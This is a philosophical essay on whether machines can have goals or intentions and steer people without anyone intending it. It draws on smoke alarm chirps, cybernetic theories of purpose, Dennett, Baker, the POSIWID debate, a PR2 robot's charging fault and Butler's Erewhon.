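# Whether machines can have goals, and steer people, without intent

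## What it means for a machine to have a goal

A smoke alarm with a weak battery chirps about once a minute until someone replaces the battery. People say the alarm "wants" a new battery, and nobody misunderstands them. Taken literally, the remark gives the alarm a goal, and philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a machine can have one. They also disagree about whether a machine can change what people do without anyone having intended it. Engineers designed the alarm to make someone get up and change the battery. Other machines, from a stalled robot to the software that picks the next video, may influence people in ways no engineer planned, and it is much less clear how the idea of a goal applies to those cases.

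"The alarm wants a new battery" can describe what the alarm causes, what its designer intended, what its user wants from it, or a goal that the alarm itself has. Even in this simple case, whether the sentence is true depends on which of these is meant.

### Four questions about one alarm

A circuit inside the alarm measures the battery's voltage at intervals and makes the alarm chirp when the voltage falls below a set level. Many people then change the battery, but some just remove it. For the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), interviewers tested 1,314 alarms in American homes and found that 9% needed a new battery and another 4% had none. Nine households said they had taken batteries out, and four of the nine cited an alarm that would not stop chirping. Ahrens (2019), in *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*,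 looked at fires in which an alarm should have sounded and did not. The battery was missing or disconnected in 43% of them and dead in 25%. These figures don't measure how often the chirp gets people to change the battery, since they exclude batteries changed on time, and cooking smoke probably leads more people to disconnect an alarm than chirping does. But the four households show that, besides prompting people to change the battery, the chirp sometimes leads them to remove it and leave the alarm without power.

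The designer's intention is easier to pin down, because manufacturers state it openly. BRK Electronics, which makes alarms, tells customers that the chirp is there to alert them to replace the battery. *Low battery warning silencing in life safety devices* (2006), a patent application, gives a fuller account and describes alarms whose chirp the user can silence with a button. The inventors objected that earlier alarms always stayed silent for the same length of time, so a user who knew that length could press the button again just before the chirp returned and put off buying a battery for as long as possible. Their alarm instead stays silent for a random period of between seven and ten hours, set by the last two bits of a counter that runs too fast for the user to predict. In a companion device, the silences also get shorter as the battery drains, and the button stops working below 7.2 volts.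 Because the chirp may now return at an inconvenient hour, the inventors argue, "the user is more likely to replace the battery as soon as possible".

*Intention*, in the ordinary sense, is a mental state of aiming at an outcome and choosing an action to bring it about. *Steering* means changing what people do in a systematic direction, by any means, with or without intention. A worn path across a lawn steers walkers even though nobody designed it.

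The user's goals for the alarm can conflict. In the CPSC survey, 90% of households called a smoke alarm "extremely necessary", but people also want to sleep, and some want to use up a battery they have paid for. Ahrens notes that a chirp that begins during the night can lead people to disable the alarm, including people who take fire safety seriously.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed a test for goals in *Intentions*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. To have a goal, a thing must keep trying when something gets in the way, and it must contain some image or description of the state it is to reach. A ball rolling downhill gets round obstacles but contains no description of the bottom of the hill. Builder, Minsky's example of a block-stacking program, rebuilds its tower whenever someone knocks it down, but it must also contain something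 like a description of a tower to pass the test. The smoke alarm does fairly well. Its chirp comes back after every silence, and it contains a set level, 7.5 volts in the patent's example, with which it compares each new measurement. If a stored number counts as a description of a wanted state, the alarm has a goal.

Any goal the alarm has is about voltage. Nothing in the alarm represents a person, a ladder or a shop that sells batteries. In the basic version of the patented design, changing the battery during a silent period has no effect until the period ends. The alarm then returns to its low-battery state, measures the voltage, and only then resumes normal operation. So the alarm's goal may be a voltage above 7.5 volts, but it took a designer to connect that goal to the alarm's effect on people, which is to get someone up a ladder.

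Minsky concludes that whether a machine "really" wants something is a distinction that exists only in an observer's mind. He points to the physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert, who showed that one can predict the rolling ball perfectly by treating it as a device for reducing its own energy. Minsky's view is reasonable for someone looking for simple descriptions, but it helps less in explaining why alarms chirp, because the answer to that question doesn't depend on which description an observer finds convenient.

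A looser notion of a goal is more useful for that question. An *effective goal* is an outcome that a system tends to bring about and that helps explain why the system behaves as it does or why it persists, whether or not anything represents that outcome. A fresh battery is an effective goal of an alarm that chirps when its battery is low, because chirping tends to get the battery replaced and alarms chirp for that reason. Rival theories of purpose disagree about whether present behaviour or a history of selection should decide such cases. A *need* is a condition that a machine requires to keep working, and the word implies no feeling. The alarm needs power, and a freezer needs a closed door. *Feedback* is the return of information about a result to the system that produced it, so that the system can correct its next action. The alarm stops chirping through feedback when its circuit measures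 the higher voltage of a new battery.

An intention requires more than an effective goal, though how much more is disputed. Berkich (2018) compares two accounts in *Machine Intentions*. Hector-Neri Castañeda held that to intend an act is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it". Lynne Rudder Baker argued from this that no machine can intend anything, because thinking "I" requires a first-person perspective, which rule-following cannot produce. Donald Davidson's account is less demanding. Someone presses a switch with the intention of lighting the room if they favour lighting the room, believe that pressing the switch will do it, and press the switch because of that attitude and that belief, in the right way. The words "in the right way" exclude cases where someone gets what they intended only by accident. For example, a man who wants to fly to England boards a plane marked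 "London" that is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker he never notices diverts it to England.

Berkich thinks that the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which built maps and chose their own routes around obstacles, came closer to Davidson's model than Baker's argument allows. He calls this intention of the crudest sort, and concedes that someone still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and attitudes. The smoke alarm is an easy case on either account, because it only compares two voltages and has no belief about what a chirp will lead to. If anyone intends the effect of the chirp, it is the alarm's designers.

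### Failing by whose standard?

It is tempting to say that the alarm gets served by failing. The difficulty lies in the word "failing".

The *function* of a thing is what it is for. A kettle boils water and steams up the window, but only boiling water is its function. A *malfunction* is a failure to perform that function, such as when a kettle no longer heats. Malfunction therefore requires a standard, and physics does not supply one, since the laws of chemistry apply equally to a flat battery and a fresh one. The standard has to come from design, use or selection, and these can conflict. If a landlord leaves a dead alarm on the ceiling to satisfy an inspector, the alarm fails by its maker's standard but is good enough by the landlord's.

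The chirping alarm has not yet failed by its maker's standard. The National Fire Protection Association's *National Fire Alarm and Signaling Code* (2019) requires alarms with a sealed battery to start chirping while the battery can still power four minutes of full fire alarm and then seven more days of chirps, at least one a minute. An alarm that meets this rule can still warn of a fire when it starts chirping, and it also signals a need. An alarm with a dead battery has failed, but it is silent, so nobody climbs a ladder to fix it. That is presumably one reason dead batteries turn up so often in the failures that Ahrens counted.

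The sealed battery also makes it hard to say whose need the chirp meets. An alarm with a replaceable battery gets its power back after chirping, whereas the owner has to throw out and replace an alarm with a sealed one. The household ends up with a working alarm either way, but only the alarm with the replaceable battery benefits from chirping. Anyone who claims that a machine gets served by failing therefore has to say whose standard it fails and whose need the service meets. A jammed printer fails by its owner's standard, and repairing it meets a need of the printer, but the owner usually gets it repaired because they have something to print.

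### Three claims

Much of the confusion about machines that get people to look after them comes from sliding between three claims:

- (a) The machine's state causes people to serve it.
- (b) Being served explains why the machine behaves as it does, or why it persists.
- (c) The machine, or someone behind it, intends this.

Claim (a) does not imply (b). A car with a flat battery causes strangers to push it. If strangers never pushed cars, batteries would go flat just as often and in the same way, so the pushing does not explain why the car stopped. The same distinction can apply within a single device. Kidde's customer note *Why Do Smoke Alarms Always Chirp in the Middle of the Night?* gives a physical explanation for the 3 a.m. chirp. A fall in room temperature raises the resistance inside an ageing battery, and most homes are coolest between 2 and 6 a.m. People do get up at three to deal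 with the alarm, but the battery would reach its weakest point at the same hour if everyone slept through it. The inventors of the random silence, however, counted on inconvenient hours. Nobody could tell from the sound of a 3 a.m. chirp whether its timing was a by-product or part of the plan.

Part (b) concerns the general pattern of chirping, not each individual chirp. An alarm chirps even in an empty house, and a new battery cannot have caused the chirp that came before it. But people's habit of changing batteries when they hear a chirp explains why engineers build alarms that chirp, and why an alarm that has been through several batteries is still on the ceiling. If chirps had never led anyone to change a battery, manufacturers would probably have dropped them long ago.

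Nor does (b) imply (c), and the reason is *selection*, a process in which some variants persist or are copied more than others because of what they do. Berkich's example is the genetic algorithm, in which a computer copies programs with random changes, discards those that do badly at some task, and builds the next generation from the rest. The resulting program may do the task well even though nobody knows how, and Berkich thinks that strictly speaking it has no programmer.

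Something similar could happen in an office with two old printers, one that rattles when its rollers wear and one that just prints fainter and fainter. The staff hear the rattle and have the rollers changed, but they don't notice the faint printer's decline until it is past repair, and they scrap it. Years later the rattling printer is still there because the rattle got it serviced, which is what (b) asserts. The staff intended each repair, but no engineer designed the rattle to prompt repairs, and the printer has no beliefs, so (c) is false. The example is invented, and we would need evidence to know whether real machines persist in this way often enough to matter.

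The smoke alarm meets (a) wherever people respond to the chirp by replacing the battery. It also meets (b), but through (c), because its designers foresaw how people would respond and built the chirp for that reason. The intention is entirely the designers', and it can fail. Some households removed the battery to stop the noise and left the alarm without a new one, though the designers intended the chirp to get the battery replaced there too.

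Different kinds of evidence are relevant to different claims. Experiments with failing robots and observations of robots stranded in public places can establish that people help, which is (a). They do not establish (b) unless someone also finds that the help shapes how such machines behave or keeps them in use. Studies of systems that learn from their users can test (b) better, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score, and researchers can sometimes change the score and see whether the behaviour goes away. Records of users defending a chatbot's persona, the stable character that a language model presents in conversation, are relevant to (a) and, if the defence kept the persona running, to the part of (b) that concerns persistence. Formal tests can address (b), but for (c) they offer only mathematical stand-ins for intention, and how well a stand-in fits is disputable.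 Direct evidence of intention still comes mainly from people, in documents like the battery patent. Interpreting any of this evidence requires first deciding, by philosophical argument, what would count as a goal or an intention. Moral and legal arguments concern who is to blame when (a) and (b) are true and (c) is not.

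## Purpose judged by behaviour

One way to decide whether a machine has a goal is to watch what it does, ignoring what its makers intended and what anyone says it is for. On this view, a state is the machine's goal if the machine keeps reaching it and returns to it after being knocked off course. The test does not require evidence of a mind, and it allows a faulty machine to have goals that its designers never gave it. Critics have objected to the view for more than seventy years, and several of their objections are good.

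### The clock and the torpedo

The classic statement is a seven-page article written during the Second World War by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the article to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

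In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to defend *teleology*, the explanation of things by the ends they lead to. Scientists distrusted it because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. The three proposed studying an object only through its inputs and outputs, and defined behaviour as any change in the object relative to its surroundings. They classified behaviour using four questions, asking each one only about behaviour that got a "yes" to the question before.

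| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed at a goal? | Purposeful | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is under way? | Feedback, or "teleological": a target-seeking torpedo | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
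| Does the object aim at where its target is going to be? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

A goal, on this scheme, is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For the torpedo, that means hitting the ship. Its mechanism picks up a signal from the target that indicates how far off course the torpedo is, and the torpedo turns to reduce the error. Then the cycle repeats. Each turn is a response to the current error, so the future hit does not have to cause it. Engineers call this kind of correction *negative* feedback because it opposes the deviation. Positive feedback adds to the deviation. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of such devices, gives the example of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, which makes the sound build to a howl.

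A clock has no such mechanism for reaching a goal. People build clocks for a purpose, and the hands move in an orderly way, but they aren't moving toward a final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but it fires just as well at random. Only the torpedo is "intrinsically purposeful". The smoke alarm with a low battery is hard to classify under this scheme, because the correction depends on a person and never happens in an empty house.

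Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that whether behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal is a vague test. They start their defence of it by arguing that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and not just an observer's interpretation, because someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to their mouth but doesn't choose which muscles to contract. That seems right about people, but a torpedo performs no voluntary acts, so the claim that it has a purpose rests entirely on how it corrects errors.

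Correction can also go wrong. A light-following machine that overshoots at every turn will swing more and more widely until it misses its target. The article compares this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. An observer could see that each swing corrects toward the mouth, but one who looked only at the result would conclude that the patient's goal was to spill the water. So even in a purely behavioural study, what a system corrects toward can differ from what it ends up doing.

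### Missing goals and too many goals

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, examined each of these definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) and argued, among other things, that they were far too broad. A still object with other things moving around it would exhibit "behaviour", since it changes relative to its surroundings. The 1943 article gives "correlation" no special definition, and in ordinary usage two things are correlated if they stand in any mutual relation. A car that runs out of petrol stops at a definite distance from the nearest lamp post, but nobody thinks it was heading for the lamp post. Requiring feedback would exclude this example, because nothing about the lamp post corrected the car's course. But feedback is meant to subdivide the broader category of purpose, whose definition still includes the car.

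Taylor also objected that people pursue things that are absent or do not exist. Someone may search a dark kitchen for matches when there are none in the house. The search is still purposeful, although no signal can come from the matches and the searcher never reaches any relation to them. On Taylor's own account, behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires something and believes the behaviour will help to get it. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man who sits on a chair that then collapses believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

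In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor, who they said seemed to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* uses as an epigraph, they imagined a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They thought it would make no important difference to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls drove it. They argued that for purpose to be useful to science, an observer must be able to recognise it in the act.

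A man chased by a car would probably agree that its purpose can be judged by its behaviour, since he has to dodge the same swerves whether a human or a machine is steering. But if he slips into a doorway, a difference appears that was not visible during the chase. A human driver may circle the block looking for him, while a car that steers only by a signal from its target can't follow him once it loses that signal.

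Minsky's test for goals, which requires a description of the wanted state as well as persistence, handles this better. In *Intentions* he calls a mechanism that combines the two a difference-engine. The description plays the role that Rosenblueth and Wiener gave to signals from the goal. A machine can store a description of matches even if there are none, and can keep comparing each drawer's contents with it and finding that they differ. This answers the objection from missing goals, but it breaks the rule against considering the machine's insides, because the test depends on whether the machine contains a description.

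The problem of too many goals is harder. Later philosophers, notably Ernest Nagel, looked for two signs of goal-directed behaviour. Behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the goal state by different routes or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if the system adjusts when something would otherwise keep it from that state. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both with the blood of mammals, which stays at about 90% water. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, its muscles change how fast they add it, and the concentration returns to its previous level.

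A marble in a bowl also passes the test. It rolls back to the bottom from any side and after any push, yet nobody thinks that it has a goal. Bedau considers several repairs, and finds a counterexample to each:

- Perhaps at least two independent variables must govern the system. But then a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity pulls on it while the local temperature changes its length.
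- Perhaps two independent forces must restore the goal state. A steel pendulum hanging over a magnet has two.
- Perhaps the system's own structure must produce the balance, as it does in a steam engine whose governor cuts the steam when the engine speeds up. If someone disconnects the governor, the balance is lost. But if someone smashes the bowl, the marble doesn't roll back either.

The 1943 scheme has a defence that these repairs leave out. It classes a marble as passive, because the energy for its return comes from whatever pushed it, so the question of goals doesn't arise. A candle flame is a harder case because it burns its own fuel and straightens after every draught, which makes it active, plastic and persistent. But it has no part that registers how far it has bent. The torpedo, the governor and the smoke alarm each have a part that registers a deviation and controls what the machine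 does next. An investigator can find such a part by opening the machine or experimenting on it, but could easily miss it by only watching.

Bedau thinks the problem is more basic and comes from trying to describe goals without mentioning value, that is, whether the goal state is good. His argument shows that steadily returning to a state isn't enough for having a goal. It is less clear that machines also need value to have goals, since a torpedo homes in on a ship the same way whether or not anything good comes of it.

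### Serving a purpose and having one

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), the philosopher Hans Jonas objected that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launched it, but it has no stake in hitting the ship. Jonas tied having a purpose to need. An animal has a stake in what it does because it must keep feeding and breathing to continue existing, whereas a machine remains the same machine when it is switched off.

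Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, makes a similar criticism of the whole tradition that grew out of the 1943 article. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, which comes from its maker or user, while organisms appear to have intrinsic purposes, which come from their own activity. Nahas argues that cyberneticists attributed intrinsic purposes to machines by redefining intrinsic purpose as a kind of behaviour, and so overlooked the agent whose goal it was. But he also notes that Rosenblueth and colleagues knew how differently machines and animals are made, and that their article compared only how each behaves toward its surroundings.

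Jonas is surely right about benefit. A torpedo that reaches its goal destroys itself, so the goal can hardly be for the torpedo's benefit. But his distinction doesn't explain where the torpedo goes, and the feedback account does. His distinction between serving a purpose and having one also leaves out an important case, a machine that reliably works toward an outcome that no designer chose and no user wants. The machine doesn't serve anyone's purpose in doing so, and on Jonas's view it has none of its own. It can still have an effective goal, because that requires only that the outcome helps to explain what the machine does or why it persists.

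### Goals as predictions

If neither the look of the behaviour nor the machine's own stake in it decides whether it has a goal, perhaps what matters is whether treating it as having one is useful. Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer meant it to. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People who play chess against a computer take the intentional stance without knowing anything about the program. They expect the computer to save its queen because it "wants" to win and "sees" the threat.

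For Dennett, a thing has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. He considers the objection that this would give goals to everything, even a lectern, since one could predict that it will stay put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. He replies that these beliefs and desires add nothing to what anyone could already predict about lecterns. Attributing beliefs and desires to the smoke alarm adds only a little more, since a person who knows about the threshold voltage can already predict the chirp.

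Critics object that this makes goals depend on the observer. They ask whether the chess computer would stop wanting to win if everyone who played it knew the program by heart. Bedau gives three reasons why human interest shouldn't decide which systems have goals. If it did, there would be no goals without humans, and undiscovered organisms would have no goals because nobody is interested in them. A person could also give the marble a goal just by caring whether it returned to the bottom of its bowl.

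These arguments work better against a theory based on interest than against Dennett's, which is based on prediction. Whether a prediction would succeed does not depend on anyone making it. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth, and so can predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he places an order. If they used only physics, they would still miss that he could have placed the same order by many other movements, with the same effect on the market. That pattern exists even if the Martians don't notice it. The objection still has some force, because two observers can find different patterns in the same behaviour, one simpler and the other more accurate, and Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about which is right. Mathematical versions of the behavioural view are meant to define how much attributing a goal must improve prediction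 before the goal counts.

Dennett's view also blurs the distinction between goals and intentions. If a machine has desires whenever attributing them successfully predicts its behaviour, it is hard to see why intentions should require more, and a torpedo would then have at least a crude intention to hit the ship. Keeping the two apart requires a more demanding account of intention.

### What the argument against machine intentions leaves standing

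Baker's account, which ties intention to the thought "I shall do it", is as demanding as any. Berkich reconstructs the argument of her article *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981) as two conflicting chains of necessary conditions. In the first, an agent in its own right must be able to form intentions, which requires a first-person perspective. Having that perspective requires being aware of one's thoughts as one's own, and therefore being self-conscious. In the second, people design and program a machine, so it works only by applying rules to separate items of input, and nothing that works only in that way is self-conscious. Therefore no machine can be an agent in its own right, however well it performs.

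Baker's argument about the first person rests on a point about language. Oedipus can sensibly demand that someone find Laius's killer, although he is the killer, because he doesn't know that the description fits him. No number of descriptions of the killer amounts to the thought "I did it". Baker concludes that no amount of third-person information compels the step to first-person knowledge, and that a computer has only third-person information.

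Berkich questions whether intentions require self-consciousness. He thinks it would be incautious to reply instead that machines might be conscious. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the sabre-toothed tiger" before he climbed would lose time and probably be killed. It may be enough for a creature to have a belief that is in fact about itself, without having the concept "I". That requires self-representation, which is much less demanding than self-consciousness.

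Baker later moved some way in this direction. She distinguished a rudimentary first-person perspective, which infants and many animals have, from the robust kind that only persons have. A dog that wants its bone and digs where it buried it reasons from its own point of view without any idea of itself as a self. Baker counted this as minimal agency. She also argued that artefacts are not inferior kinds of object just because people made them for a purpose. Together these steps make it harder to exclude robots merely because they are machines, though neither shows that robots have intentions.

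Even if Baker's original argument succeeds completely, the torpedo still turns when the ship turns. None of her premises is about error correction, and her conclusion is about agents and their intentions. To conclude that machines have no goals at all, one would have to add that every goal is an intention, or depends on an intention in the thing that has the goal. Her argument doesn't support that addition, so a machine can have an effective goal even if no machine could ever intend anything.

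### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and a leading figure in cybernetics, summed up the behavioural view in the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", often shortened to POSIWID. In a 2001 lecture he called it "bald fact", and a better place to start than claims of good intention. He also said that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. The slogan is useful to a consultant whose clients may defend a failing procedure by repeating what they set it up to achieve, because the consultant can use it to turn the conversation to what the procedure has achieved.

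In April 2025 Scott Alexander attacked the slogan on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If it were true, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, the purpose of the Ukrainian military would be to get stuck in a years-long stalemate with Russia, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital and the military partly fail at what they try to do, and the emissions are a side effect of carrying passengers. Read literally, the slogan rules out both partial failures and side effects. Alexander suggested that people who like it should try saying "There is no such thing as an unintended consequence" instead.

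Many readers replied that Alexander had misunderstood the slogan, though they disagreed about how. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* lists nine different meanings they offered. One commenter read it as a method for analysts, who should treat a system as a black box and disregard what anyone claims it is for. Alexander accepted that as a choice for specialists but thought it a poor rule for everyone else, because they can learn a lot about why a government banned some export by reading what its officials wrote and finding out who lobbied them.

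Another commenter, Aashish Reddy, defended applying the slogan to bureaucracies whose bad results come from their own incentives. Civil servants may say they want rapid innovation, but their organisation rewards caution. Alexander replied that one can simply say that the goal is rapid change and the actual effect, because of perverse incentives, is to prevent it. This reply seems too quick. If the organisation rewards caution, promotes cautious people and resists attempts to speed it up, then caution is not only an effect but also helps to explain how the organisation behaves. That makes it an effective goal, even if every civil servant sincerely wants change.

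Alexander's best argument is about prediction, and it closely resembles Dennett's. Iran's intelligence service has often failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. Someone who assumes that its purpose is to keep them out will expect it to question staff and intercept messages, and will predict its behaviour far better than someone who does not assume this. The hospital example is a sharper test. Suppose the hospital's cure rate is on course to rise to 70%, and an adviser proposes a way to bring it back down to 66%. The managers would fire the adviser, because although the hospital cures two-thirds of its patients, nobody there is trying to keep the rate at that level.

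Leah Libresco Sargeant, another commenter, proposed a similar test, under which a bad result is a side effect if the system would happily switch to getting the good result without it. The emissions from New York's diesel buses are clearly a side effect by this test. If the city replaced those buses with electric ones, passengers would travel as before, and no part of the bus system would work to restore the emissions. Alexander liked the test but noted that people within a system may disagree about switching. A charity's board and donors might gladly stop paying its chief executive if the poor lost nothing by it, but the chief executive would not. Sometimes there is no single system to test. In San Francisco, he suggested, some groups build shelters for homeless people and others oppose forcing people into them. Each side does what it says it does, and prolonged homelessness results from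 their conflict without being the purpose of either side.

Alexander made one concession that matters for machines. A reader cited the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that you find out a system's purpose by watching how it behaves. The reader added that some systems adapt and keep moving toward an outcome even when people push against them. Alexander agreed that it makes sense to talk this way about an undesigned system with no humans in it.

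The slogan is therefore false as a definition, but behaviour is still good evidence of a system's goal, and often better evidence than its official description, provided that it includes what happens when someone interferes with the outcome. If the system restores the outcome, or reaches it by another route, that outcome may be its goal. If the outcome disappears and the system doesn't respond, it was probably a side effect. The marble in its bowl also passes this test, so one still has to ask what produces the response. Behaviour alone, even under interference, doesn't establish that anyone intended the outcome.

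### The robot that plugged itself in with full batteries

Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* (2010) includes a small test case for these ideas. Programmers had given the PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, the ability to find an outlet and recharge. In a passage quoted by ArtsJournal, Kelly reports that some unexpected "wants" emerged before the software was perfected. One robot "craved plugging in even when its batteries were full". Another once drove off without properly unplugging and dragged its cord behind it. Kelly doesn't say in the passage how often either behaviour occurred or what was wrong with the code, so any verdict on the robots' purposes has to be conditional.

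Kevin Kelly uses "want" loosely. In *What Technology Wants*, an essay on his website The Technium, he explains that he means tendencies, not deliberations, and remarks that a large machine will "want" to stall in certain conditions. In that sense every recurring fault is a want, and saying that the robot "wants" something adds nothing to what we already knew about it.

The feedback account is more informative. If the robot located the outlet, steered toward it and corrected its path on the way, then being plugged in was its goal in the same sense that hitting the ship is the torpedo's. The robot's full batteries don't change this. They show only that its goal was to be plugged in rather than charged, and that reaching this goal met no need at the time.

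A faulty gauge might instead have reported an empty battery, so the robot was pursuing charge on bad information. Dennett's stance can accommodate both explanations, one as a strange desire and the other as an ordinary desire with a false belief, and the trips to the outlet would look the same. If the gauge were corrected and the robot then stayed away from the outlet when full, that would show that charge was the goal all along. On Minsky's account, one would also check whether the description that the software compared with the robot's present state included a plug or a level of charge. Neither explanation requires an intention, on Baker's account or even on a less demanding one.

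The dragged cord is different because nothing in Kelly's report suggests that the robot was trying to keep it. If the cord had caught on a table leg and come loose, the robot would presumably have driven on without going back for it. The dragging was a side effect of the robot's failure to unplug, so it is a mistake to call it a want, although Kelly presents the two incidents together.

The critic at ArtsJournal points out that we are the ones who judge the software imperfect because the robot returned to the outlet with full batteries. That is correct, but the robot did malfunction by its engineers' standard. They built it to recharge so that it could get on with other work, and unnecessary recharging left less time for that work. The behavioural view has no such standard of its own. Bedau objects that this view would therefore count a defective system as directed to the wrong goal, because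 the wrong state is the one the system persistently seeks. A behaviourist could accept this and say that the robot had a genuine goal of being plugged in.

The craving could therefore have been both a want and a fault. If the robot steered for the outlet whatever its charge, it had an effective goal, and that goal was the fault. If the gauge was faulty, the robot had the goal the engineers intended but a wrong reading of its charge. Watching the robot longer could help decide between these explanations, but it could not show that plugging in with full batteries was an error. That depends on what the engineers built the robot to do or, on accounts that judge purpose by selection, on which past effects explain why it has its parts and habits.

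## Purpose judged by selection, and how breakdown could serve a machine

Most machines exist because they do something useful. But if a thing's purpose depends on which of its past effects explain why it is still around, breaking down might also be a purpose of some machines, even though nobody designed them to fail. This could happen if owners repaired only the machines that broke down conspicuously, because those machines would still be around as a result of breaking down.

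### Butler's machines

The English novelist Samuel Butler described most of this idea in his 1872 satire *Erewhon*. It is set in a country whose people destroyed most of their machines after reading a treatise against them, parts of which the narrator translates in the chapter called *The Book of the Machines*. The treatise's writer points to living things that pursue their interests without any sign of a mind. A fly-eating plant closes on insects but ignores a raindrop or a stick, and a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots toward the window. The writer thinks machines have begun to do the same, since a locomotive gets out of the way when another whistles, though for now only because its driver hears the whistle.

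The next chapter, *The Machines—Continued*, makes the main claim, that machines "will only serve on condition of being served". According to the writer, neglected machines smash themselves and anyone within reach, or refuse to work at all. The stoker is the engine's cook, and he depends on colliers, coal merchants and the crews of coal ships, so more people may already be looking after machines than after other people. The writer also answers the objection that machines can't be alive because they don't breed. Red clover can't breed without the bumblebee, yet everyone agrees that clover has a reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of the machines' in the same way. One might add that the bee can play this part without knowing what it is doing for the clover.

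Butler also has the writer raise the objection that a machine "is doomed to extinction" once it stops doing what people expect of it, because machines exist because they are useful. The writer answers that people now depend on machines too, and would die out in six weeks if they lost every tool, all machine-made food and the knowledge needed to make more machines. The writer adds that scrapping old machines does machinery no harm as long as people build better ones, and that anyone who fails to build them falls behind competitors who do.

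This answer changes the subject from the individual machine to machinery as a whole. Machinery may gain when an owner scraps a stalled engine and buys a better one, but the stalled engine doesn't. If owners keep replacing engines that stall with engines that run, stalls will become rarer over time. The stoker comes when the engine stops only because he wants its work, so people keep feeding and mending the engine because of the work it does.

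Butler didn't believe the treatise. In a letter to Charles Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called its theory "obviously absurd" and said he had wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. He had in mind Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity that argues from likenesses between religion and nature. Some reviewers thought he was ridiculing Darwin. He denied this in the novel's *Preface to Second Edition* and described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". So the likeness between people and bees proves nothing by itself, and taking it literally requires a theory of when an effect counts as a purpose.

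### How an effect can explain its own cause

Philosophers have proposed several sources for an artefact's function. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, lists the designer's intentions, the users' practices and goals, the artefact's role in a larger system, and its history of selection and use. The last two could give a machine a function that nobody intended.

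The modern debate about histories goes back to Larry Wright's article "Functions" (1973), which "decisively re-oriented" the subject, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993) in *Functions*. Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts thump and pump blood, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so only pumping is their function. X may be there because an engineer installed it for its effect or because of natural selection, so Wright's account covers designed things without requiring a designer.

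Christopher Boorse soon found a counterexample involving a breakdown. A scientist runs a laser supplied with chlorine through a rubber hose. The hose breaks, and the escaping gas knocks him unconscious before he can mend it. The break persists because it releases gas, which disables the person who would otherwise mend it, and the release of gas is a consequence of the break. By Wright's definition, then, the break has the function of releasing gas, which hardly anyone would accept. If Wright's definition were enough, breakdowns could acquire functions very easily.

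Later theories exclude the broken hose by placing stricter requirements on a thing's history. For Ruth Millikan, a thing has a *proper function* if earlier things of its kind were copied because of some effect they had. The break in the hose wasn't copied from earlier breaks, so it has no proper function. The philosopher Justin Garson explains that, on Millikan's theory, a new thing can have a *derived* proper function if something that already has a function produced it as a means of performing that function. A one-off gadget can thus get a function from its inventor's purposes, and if manufacturers then copy it because it works, it gains a direct function.

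This kind of theory explains malfunction more easily than the behavioural view does, because it bases a thing's purpose on its history rather than on what it can do now. A heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping, so its failure to pump counts as a malfunction.

Being selected may not be enough to give a trait a function. Some traits spread while harming the organism that carries them, and David Buller notes that biologists don't credit such "subversive" traits with functions. Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore required that a trait have helped the larger system that contains it. A fault that persists by keeping the repairer away from an ailing machine would fail this requirement, while a fault that brings the repairer might meet it.

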